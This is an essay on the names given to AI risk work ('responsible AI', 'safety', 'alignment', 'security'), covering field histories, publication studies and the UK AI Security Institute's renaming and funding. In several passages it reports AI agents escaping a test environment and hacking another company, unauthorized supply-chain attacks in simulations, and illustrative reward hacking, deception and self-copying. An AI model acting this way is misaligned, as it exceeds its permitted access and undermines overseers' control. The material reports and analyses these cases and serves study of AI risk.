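Policies may have spread faster than organizations' ability to carry them out. The average organization scored 2.3 on a four-point scale of how developed its responsible AI practices were, meaning it was still working them into its operations. The share that called their own response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. This could indicate decoupling, though organizations may also have become more honest about their weaknesses with experience. The name can hardly explain the growth in jobs and policies, because it stayed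 the same. Regulation is a likelier cause, since 60% of organizations said the EU's data protection law influenced what they did.

The departments that take on this work may not be growing. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information technology, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report. The median privacy team had five members, down from eight a year earlier, and 43% of respondents considered their privacy budget too small. A company could therefore assign responsible AI to a department and adopt a policy on it without adding staff to do the work.

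The division of labour may still change. Ashley Casovan, director of IAPP's AI Governance Center, says in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that "there isn't a consistent model yet". In some companies, privacy staff add AI to their existing duties, while in others the AI work has grown so much that somebody else has taken over privacy.

### Andrew Ng's case for "responsible AI" over "AI safety"

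Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, thinks "responsible AI" should replace "AI safety". He made the case in *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, which he wrote the week Vice President Vance spoke in Paris.

Ng argues that AI, like a laptop, is a general-purpose technology, and that it does harm only through particular applications, such as fake pornography of real people or unsafe medical diagnoses. People can use a laptop well or badly, but he does not consider the machine itself safe or unsafe, so he finds the idea of "laptop safety" obviously flawed. In his view, "AI safety" wrongly suggests that the danger lies in the technology, while "responsible AI" reminds people of their duty not to build harmful applications and to discourage others from misusing good ones.

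Laptops are a poor example, because manufacturers have had to recall some whose batteries caught fire. Ng concedes that some products are dangerous because of how their makers built them. The best reply to him is that an unsafe AI model, like an unsafe aeroplane, is likely to cause an accident even when the person operating it is skilled and attentive.

Stanford HAI describes a test of 26 models on the same 6,000 factual questions. The rate at which a model gave a false answer when it could have answered "I don't know" ranged from 22% to 94%. Every model had the same task, so the differences must come from how the companies built them. A doctor who uses one of the worst models with great care still has a less reliable tool than a colleague with one of the best. Ng could rightly answer that the doctor's hospital chose the wrong application, since making things up does little harm in a model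 that writes fairy tales. To make the right choice, though, the hospital needs somebody to test the model itself.

His argument is even weaker for loss of control. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked others did so during a test, when no customer had chosen a harmful use for it. A company that looked only for irresponsible applications could have missed the danger.

Ng also predicts that the change of terms would lead to "more thoughtful conversations", but he offers no evidence. Duran and colleagues' interviews give some reason to doubt this prediction, since "responsible AI" was one of the terms that made product teams defensive.

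Much of the disagreement is about which risks are serious. Ng believes that the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park slowed European AI by wasting time on "science-fiction AI fears". If he is right, a name that draws attention away from those fears saves effort. People who expect AI to escape human control would see that shift as a loss, even if they agreed with him that the name has this effect.

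## "AI safety" and "alignment" as names

Ng would like to retire "AI safety", which is one of several names used by the people he was criticizing. Over some twenty years, those who worry about losing control of AI have called their work "Friendly AI", "AI safety", "alignment" and "control". They often changed the name to reach new people or to correct a misunderstanding the old one had caused.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

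In April 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, announced a long paper on "Friendly AI" in a message titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. He sent it to a mailing list of Extropians, futurists who hoped technology would free people from limits such as ageing. When he published the full text that June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked for comments from "the academic and futurist communities". His publisher was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

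The word "friendly" was easy to explain to newcomers. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction on the futurist website KurzweilAI.net, contrasted Friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. But "friendly" also suggests warm feelings, and Yudkowsky had to explain that he meant behaviour people would roughly call friendly, not a copy of human friendship in a machine. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller, for instance, would direct cars to whichever side of the road led to fewer accidents. A professor who saw "Friendly AI" at the top of a grant application might still have thought the project was to build a conversational robot.

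In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote an essay about the "value alignment problem". He urged AI researchers in general to change their field's goal from intelligence alone to intelligence that provably serves human values.

MIRI changed its vocabulary at about the same time. In the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, someone who worked on MIRI's papers reports that drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. This person recalls that Russell suggested the term, but when another contributor asked Russell, he said he had not coined the name of the problem.

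MIRI deliberately left out the word "value". Its staff did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem, an impression that "Friendly" had also given. They also thought that "value alignment" could sound like a negotiation to reconcile human values with machine values.

*AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, argues against two other names. It says that "control problem" sounds adversarial, like a crew wrestling with a rocket that is already pointing the wrong way, and that "AI safety" makes good behaviour sound like an extra, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down. The argument is aimed at people who build AI and might otherwise leave the problem to somebody else. Taken literally, it counts against having a separate alignment department at all, because good behaviour would be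 part of the work of building AI.

The word's later success owed much to the people and institutions that used it. An answer in the forum discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* notes that Shapiro and Shachter had already published a paper on "value alignment" in 2002, but it received only 18 citations. By this account, "AI alignment" became popular in 2018, when it appeared in the name of a newsletter in April and of an online research forum in July. OpenAI and DeepMind also adopted it. Russell himself moved to other terms, using "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. This is one person's reconstruction, but if it is right, wording alone cannot explain the term's success, because the same phrase failed in 2002 and succeeded after 2014.

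### "AI safety" for machine learning researchers

While MIRI was promoting "alignment", a group at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley used "safety" to reach mainstream machine learning researchers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) complained that public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines. They thought researchers could study accidents productively without these scenarios, which they said led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

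They defined an accident as harm that a system causes although its designer had something else in mind. To show what a researcher could work on straight away, they described a cleaning robot that might go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away somebody's phone because nobody has time to check each decision (scalable oversight).
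- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

None of this requires the reader to believe in superintelligence. A graduate student who thought Yudkowsky's worries were absurd could still write a thesis on reward hacking, and the result might help address those worries.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they left these subjects out of their paper. They presented this choice as a division of labour and did not rank the harms. The omission meant that "safety" in this technical sense excluded discrimination from early on.

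*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's five problems with real cases and looks for aspects that the definitions miss. One difficulty is that whether a harm counts as an accident depends on what the designer wanted. If a landlord asks for software that rejects every applicant who has ever been evicted, and the software does so, families may be left without a home, but this doesn't count as an accident because the software worked as intended.

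### Two meanings of "alignment"

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave "alignment" a narrower meaning in 2018. He proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Such an AI can still make mistakes. An assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them is aligned with him even if he prefers oranges.

Christiano had called this problem "AI control" and switched after others objected to the name. He was writing for people who already worked on the subject, and he wanted to separate the problem of giving an AI the right motives from the problem of working out what is good. He considered the first more urgent and expected the two to need different methods.

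Arbital's much broader definition covered everything involved in developing advanced AI that "produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano objected that almost anyone could claim to be doing that, including people who only make AI more capable. His critics replied that a narrow definition would make the problems it left out, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems, look less important. Christiano accepted that a definition should not settle which research deserves priority.

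The choice of definition can affect who gets money. *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for funding proposals by Christiano, used a broader definition, "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests", but then narrowed the call to existential risk and excluded short-term problems. Christiano expected the money to go to topics outside the usual research in machine learning or to people with unusual backgrounds. Somebody working on biased hiring software could reasonably think her work fit the definition, but the next few lines excluded it. The name was too vague to show which work was eligible, so applicants had to rely on the description.

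### One word for chatbot refusals and human extinction

"Safety" was already a broad term before chatbots became popular. A participant quoted earlier recalls that around 2015 it covered both human extinction and self-driving car crashes. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies also used the word for training chatbots to refuse requests, such as those for racist jokes or bomb-making instructions.

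There was a technical reason to group teaching chatbots to refuse requests with keeping far more capable systems under control. Developers teach a chatbot to refuse by having people rate its answers and then training it to produce answers that score well, and researchers hope that related methods will work for the more capable systems. The same employee can therefore work on both problems, so her company has little reason to give her two job titles.

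A shared name can mislead people about what a company has achieved, because the goals differ even though the methods overlap. A commenter on the forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* imagines an AI that will certainly never conquer humanity but kills thousands of people a year. If its makers called it "safe" because they were thinking only of extinction, the public would rightly feel deceived. The opposite mistake is more likely today. A company could report that its chatbot now refuses 99% of offensive requests and call this progress on safety, without having tested whether the model would resist being shut down.

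A shared name can also turn people against work they would otherwise support. Someone annoyed by a chatbot that refuses to write a crime scene might conclude that "AI safety" is censorship, and so oppose testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Limits on what a chatbot may discuss give power to whoever sets them, which is a reason to debate those limits separately from such testing.

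One argument for "safety" is that outsiders understand the word. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, someone who teaches undergraduates about the subject at Smith College prefers it for that reason. *Don't call it AI alignment* objects to "alignment" because people disagree too much about ethics for there to be an agreed set of values for an AI to align with, and argues that what matters is keeping humans in control. "Alignment" can also be too broad, since, as one commenter there observes, an image generator that draws a hand with the wrong number of fingers is misaligned but harms nobody.

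These are the opinions of people already interested in the subject. The survey in which Britons rated "AI safety" highly did not include "alignment", so it does not show which term works better with the public. For a company, the simplest solution is probably to keep "safety" in the department's name and name each part of the budget after the harm it addresses, so that money for chatbot refusals is not counted as money for preventing loss of control.

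### The growth of safety research

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

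The timing suggests that the name was not the main cause. "AI safety" had been in use for years by 2020, when hardly any conference papers were about safety. Their share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, after chatbots had become widely used products. The kinds of research also changed. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60% were about attacking, defending, constraining or testing them.

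Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were directly about catastrophe: controlling AI that resists its developers, detecting AI that schemes against them, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. The true share is probably higher, because Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of this work. Even so, a student who joined an "AI safety" group to prevent human extinction could easily end up studying a different problem, such as how to stop a chatbot from swearing.

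In the study's best-known comparison, only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The definitions explain much of this gap. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, so it is unsurprising that most of it mentions them. They defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. An abstract that warned AI could kill everyone, but mentioned no other harm, would therefore have counted as mentioning no harm to people.

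The 11% is also an average of very different kinds of work:

| Type of safety research | Papers | Share mentioning harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5% |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 422 | 22% |
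| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 26% |
| Audits and tests by outsiders | 13 | 46% |

Researchers who examine a model's internal workings rarely mention people in their abstracts, because their subject doesn't require it. Those who test finished products mention people more often. The average rate of such mentions would therefore change if the mix of research changed, even if each researcher's interest in the public stayed the same.

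Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one that leading AI companies use to decide which risks require action. To see how much this choice mattered, they compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who count work on the robustness of ordinary AI systems as safety. Among the papers that both studies covered, their model's labels matched 81% of the earlier study's "ethics" labels but only 27% of its "safety" labels. The model classified most of the other "safety" papers as reliability or general machine learning. With the broader definition, the share of safety papers would have been higher in 2020 and would probably have grown less since then.

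The findings on race are harder to attribute to definitions. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The model also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, whichever class the paper was in. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

Some of these papers were about harm caused by safety measures. Software that filters out toxic language, for example, can wrongly penalize people who write in African American English. The researchers who discovered such problems called them ethics problems, so someone who builds these filters and reads only safety papers could miss the evidence of this harm.

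### How far apart the two fields are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked how often AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the publications of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

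Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", a term that suggests more hostility than the data show. A paper needed a score of at least 3 on one of the scales to be classed differently. A safety paper that cited ethics research in its introduction without discussing it would usually have scored 2. 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field at least once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't measure motive. A researcher who found a faster way to detect corrupted training data may have had nothing to say about ethics.

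The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers rated 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model at first. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their ratings, so the final agreement figure does not come from independent judgements.

The remaining 163 papers did engage with the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to combine the two constructively (2.14% against 1.19%). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields meet most directly over whose values an AI should follow. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields constructively dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of those that did not engage with the other field.

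Safety and ethics researchers also tend to co-author separately, though less than the headline figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups and found that 58.0% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, which they present as evidence that the link between the fields is fragile. But when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few very prolific people connecting everyone else.

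Their test of distance is more convincing. They found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The two groups are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance, but some of their members are still connected.

None of the three studies can separate the effect of the names from that of differences in training, employers and funders.

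### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for this work in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already led its alignment research. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort.

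The team apparently never received it. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

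Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the 20% share would have shrunk as the company bought more computing power, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If its computing power grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4% of the total.

A grand new name and a well-known leader, Ilya Sutskever, did not secure the computing budget for OpenAI's Superalignment team, because the people who allocated computing power also had products to launch. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and Meta's Responsible AI team lost out under similar pressure, so "alignment" seems to have offered no more protection than "ethics" or "responsible". The name probably did not cause the team's end either. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which would have weakened any team he led.

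OpenAI's promise did let journalists compare the published figure with what the team received, which they could not have done with a general commitment to safety. A team that wants to hold its employer to a promise should therefore care more about a dated, measurable amount than about its own name.

OpenAI has continued to call this research "alignment", and in late 2025 it started an Alignment Research Blog. It also used the word in a quite different sense for its "Mission Alignment" team, which was meant to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI set up that team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026.

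### Protecting focus or leaving people out

Researchers disagree about whether AI safety and AI ethics should be separate fields. Roytburg and Miller describe one argument on each side. Critics of AI safety say it distracts from harm that is already happening by drawing money, talent and attention towards disasters that may never occur. Critics of AI ethics say its demands are hard to turn into engineering. For example, a developer told that a model should be "just" may not know what to change in its training.

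Silva and Oduro make a stronger version of the first criticism, arguing that the scope of "safety" determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as evidence of the attitude they object to. He said in 2023 that replacement by a more intelligent species of machine was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They also cite Gebru and Torres, who trace the intellectual roots of the safety movement to eugenics.

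The argument about the field's roots is the weakest part of their case. A test that stops a model from helping someone make a nerve agent protects Black people as much as anyone else, whatever the field's founders believed. Hinton could also care a great deal about discrimination and still make his comparison, since he was comparing it with the end of human control. Silva and Oduro's argument about the toxicity filters is stronger, because people in the safety field built something that hurt a particular group, and the evidence appeared under a name other than "safety."

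There is a reasonable case for specialization. A team of five that tests whether AI models give help with biological weapons needs biologists, secure computers and secrecy. If it also had to handle bias in hiring software, which requires employment lawyers and access to job applicants, it might do both jobs badly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour more cooperation, concede that separate fields can pursue independent ideas without diluting them, avoid divisive arguments about values and protect their funding from political disputes. But researchers in each field may reinvent what those in the other already know, and there may be no one responsible for problems that fall between the fields.

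The evidence on whether safety takes resources from ethics is mixed. The share of ethics papers held steady across the ten conferences while safety research grew, which suggests that safety was not crowding ethics out. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. Paper counts are also a poor measure of funding, and a foundation with a fixed budget or a company with room for one more team does have to choose between safety and ethics.

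Inside companies, the exclusion is clearest in the written frameworks for when a dangerous model requires extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for discrimination. Under such a framework, a model that started rejecting Black applicants for housing would not trigger the formal review that a slight improvement at helping hackers could. The company may have a separate policy for discrimination, but that policy would need its own power to delay a launch.

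Two companies have written broader frameworks. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes, even though it is titled a framework for "secure AI".

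## "AI security" as the name, and the British institute that adopted it

Cohere is unusual in counting discrimination as part of "secure AI", because most definitions of security involve an attacker. Lin and colleagues break a security problem down into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A safety problem can arise without an adversary. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but still vulnerable to a hacker taking over the steering.

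Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make nearly the same distinction. They add that developers' safety measures for language models reduce accidental harm but hold up poorly against deliberate attack. One reason is that making a failure rare protects people from accidents much better than from attackers. If a bank's chatbot reveals a customer's address once in a million conversations, a safety engineer might reasonably accept the risk, but an attacker who works out which question triggers the mistake can trigger it repeatedly.

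### A leak with no attacker

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to send a supplier an invoice, and the agent also attaches a spreadsheet of customers' medical records. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure because no adversary caused it by, for example, hacking the agent or hiding instructions in an email.

The company's head of security would have good reason to disagree. Zhao (2026) notes in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same") that the international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as keeping information confidential, intact and available. The agent broke confidentiality, so by that definition security failed, whether or not anyone intended the breach.

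Zhao also gives a rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby, who study critical systems: safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings do to the system. This rule doesn't settle how to classify the leak either. The leak counts as a safety failure because the agent harmed the customers, who are part of the surroundings. But if the company thinks of the records as part of the system, then the system has damaged itself, which neither definition covers.

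The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was harder still. During a test, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had suffered an attack, but OpenAI had no outside attacker to look for. British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the incident under the heading of safety in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute studies similar behaviour under the name "security". In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations.

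After an agent leaks data, security staff can cut off its access to the records, and safety staff can find out why it chose the wrong file. But each group may think the problem belongs to the other.

### One Chinese word for both

English speakers can argue about the line between safety and security because they have a word for each, but Chinese engineers normally use *anquan* for both. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering, opens with the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which kept the abbreviation AISI. The usual Chinese translation would be the same for both names.

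Zhao's complaint is that Chinese researchers have to work out the difference from context each time, so it never becomes standard in paper titles, databases or review checklists. Zhao does not claim that they are unaware of it. In one of Zhao's examples, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker could defeat that argument by getting past the check on software updates and changing how the car detects obstacles. If the review documents use *anquan* for every problem, the reviewers may ask for a longer list of dangerous situations and never ask who might tamper with the updates.

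To prevent this, Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for guarding people and buildings. Laws and national standards would keep their official names, and authors would add a note explaining which meaning applies.

The argument is plausible, but Zhao has not tested whether Chinese reviewers miss more attacks than reviewers who work in English. Some of the paper's evidence suggests that engineers have kept work on faults separate from work on attacks while using one word for both. China has separate national standards for faults in a car's electronics and for attacks on its data connections, though both use *anquan* in their Chinese titles.

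English speakers still disagree about the words "safety" and "security". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, lists clearer language as a priority so that different communities have enough common ground when they discuss "AI security".

### National security and exceptional priority

In politics, "security" usually refers to the survival of the state. *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes *securitization*, in which a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, the leader can justify measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or a decision without the usual debate. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, and it applies whether or not the danger is real.

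This gives a head of AI risk an obvious motive for choosing the word "security". A finance minister might fund "national security" first but make an "AI ethics" unit compete with every other request.

Arnold Wolfers, a political scientist at Yale, had warned about such uses in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952). He observed that the phrase might mean different things to different people, or nothing precise at all, and could let anyone give a favoured policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". He wanted people who used the term to specify what they meant, but he did not want to abolish it.

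*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the US government when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Amazon argued that open markets and policies favouring new technology would do the most for the American economy and national security. Someone who wanted compulsory tests for dangerous models could have appealed to national security just as easily. The paper argues that such appeals turn policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival, and make it very hard to argue for regulation.

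An AI team that calls its work "security" may get the attention of powerful people without knowing how they will respond. They might fund the team's tests, or they might decide that testing slows the country down in a race with China.

### What the British government said had changed

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute, gave more detail. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four likely subjects for early tests:

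- whether AI could help people commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or obtain weapons
- effects on society, including loss of privacy, manipulation, biased output and systemic discrimination
- how well a system's safeguards resist people who try to break them
- loss of control, for instance through systems that deceive their operators or copy themselves

DSIT also stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

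By February 2025 Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted him as promising that the institute's work "won't change" and stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

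Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described these as "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its launch, likewise said its focus had been on security "from the start".

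This is wrong as an account of the official remit, because in 2023 ministers had promised tests for bias and DSIT had included systemic discrimination in the plan. It could still be right about how the staff spent their time. DSIT had described the four subjects only as likely, and a new team of a few dozen people might have started with weapons and cyberattacks and done little on discrimination. A count of the staff working on bias in January 2025 would settle the question, but neither Kyle nor Hogarth gave one.

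The meaning of "security" changed along with the name. In 2023 DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious attack, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI, "deliberate or accidental". A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write convincing letters is not attacking the chatbot, so DSIT would then have counted the fraud as a safety problem, whereas Kyle counted it as a security problem. The government had moved fraud and weapons from "safety" to "security", so the institute could keep working on both under its new name.

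Kyle's stated test for what the institute should cover was how serious a risk was, and he evidently did not place discrimination among the most serious. The presence of an adversary does not explain his choices either. He put bias outside the institute's focus but kept the risk of AI systems escaping their developers' control, though neither requires a human attacker. He told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

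### The institute before and after

The government and the institute published these details under each name:

| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Among the planned tests | Outside its focus |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Among the planned tests | A research area called "Human Influence" |
| Loss of control | Among the planned tests | Research on alignment, control and autonomy |
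| Crime | Cybercrime among the planned tests | A criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office |
| Partners | Ethics and responsible AI groups; defence and national security experts | Home Office, defence scientists and cyber security bodies |
| Staff | Two dozen researchers (February 2024) | More than 100 technical staff |
| Funding | £100 million for its predecessor; a conditional promise to continue the 2024–25 level | £66 million for 2025–26, then £60 million a year planned; £120 million more announced in October 2026 |

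The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition. The government launched it when it renamed the institute, and one of the team's first tasks was to look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Home Office is responsible for policing, so it had an obvious interest in that work and might have joined even if the institute had still been called the "AI Safety Institute".

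Most of the other research continued. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes the plans the institute published that May, which covered cyberattacks and criminal misuse but also human control over AI, alignment, disruption to society and the manipulation of people's opinions. The AI Security Institute's *About* gives a similar list. An alignment researcher who joined before February 2025 could have continued much the same work, though the new name described it less well.

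Apart from the institute's own name, neither its old mission statement nor its new one contains "safety" or "security". In the AI Safety Institute's *About us*, the aim was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. In the AI Security Institute's *About us*, it is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

The change in partners was smaller than Kyle's announcement suggested. He named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, but DSIT had already planned in 2023 to draw on defence and national security experts. It had also planned to build on the work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two academic programmes on responsible AI for its tests of effects on society. Kyle left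 these groups out. Staff may still talk to them, but a minister who wants to show a focus on security has little reason to mention them.

### Staff and money

The staff figures are weak evidence that the new name helped recruitment. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported two dozen researchers three months after its launch. The later figure of more than 100 is for "technical staff", which may be a wider group. The two figures also don't show how much of the growth came in the year before the renaming, when a new organization would have been hiring quickly anyway. To judge the name's effect, we would need to know how many technical staff the institute had in February 2025 and how many people applied for each job before and after the change.

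The early budget figures do not fit the idea that "security" brings exceptional priority. In June 2025, four months after the name change, the government allotted the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) later spread this over four years, at £60 million a year until 2029–30. That annual sum was 9% less than the £66 million for 2025–26, before inflation, and DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations".

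Other research bodies did better in the same plan. DSIT expected the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious scientific projects and has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029–30. The AI Security Institute might have suffered a larger cut under its old name. But DSIT had promised in 2023 to continue the 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade if the institute still needed it, and that promise may explain the institute's budget better than the renaming Kyle announced in Munich.

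Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government pledged an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to two years of its planned budget, and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package partly as a way to keep the country safe from threats.

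By then, the institute had used its new name for 20 months. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during tests in the preceding months, which explain the timing much better than the name change does. The new name may have made the request easier to defend, since the government justified the spending by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". But the institute would also have had a strong case under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, after AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company.

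In July 2025 Kyle also wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, proposing that it shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability. The government minister Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, described the proposal to the House of Lords that November, when the institute still had its old name. The government evidently thought it could redirect a research body without adding "security" to its name.

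### Alignment research under a security name

On 30 July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. This was early evidence against the fear that it would drop its work on losing control of AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million. The fund offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud computing business contributed up to £5 million in computing credits.

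Kyle justified the project in terms of the new name, describing alignment as central to the institute's work of "safeguarding our national security". In the same press release, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, spoke of highly capable systems that might act "in ways beyond our ability to control". A minister who cared about defence and a researcher who feared losing control of AI could therefore support the project for different reasons.

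The first round far exceeded the launch figure, awarding over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several charitable funders had supported the launch, and OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute were among those that joined later.

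This is good evidence that "security" did not drive away people who care about alignment, but much weaker evidence that the word attracted them. The fund had its own name, in which an academic looking for a grant would have seen "Alignment" first. Anthropic and OpenAI already did alignment research and had their own reasons to pay for more of it. Like the executives who hedged over "nanotechnology", the institute could use one word with researchers and another with ministers.

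The £27 million also isn't all British public money, so it shouldn't be added to the institute's budget. It isn't a yearly commitment either. The institute considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

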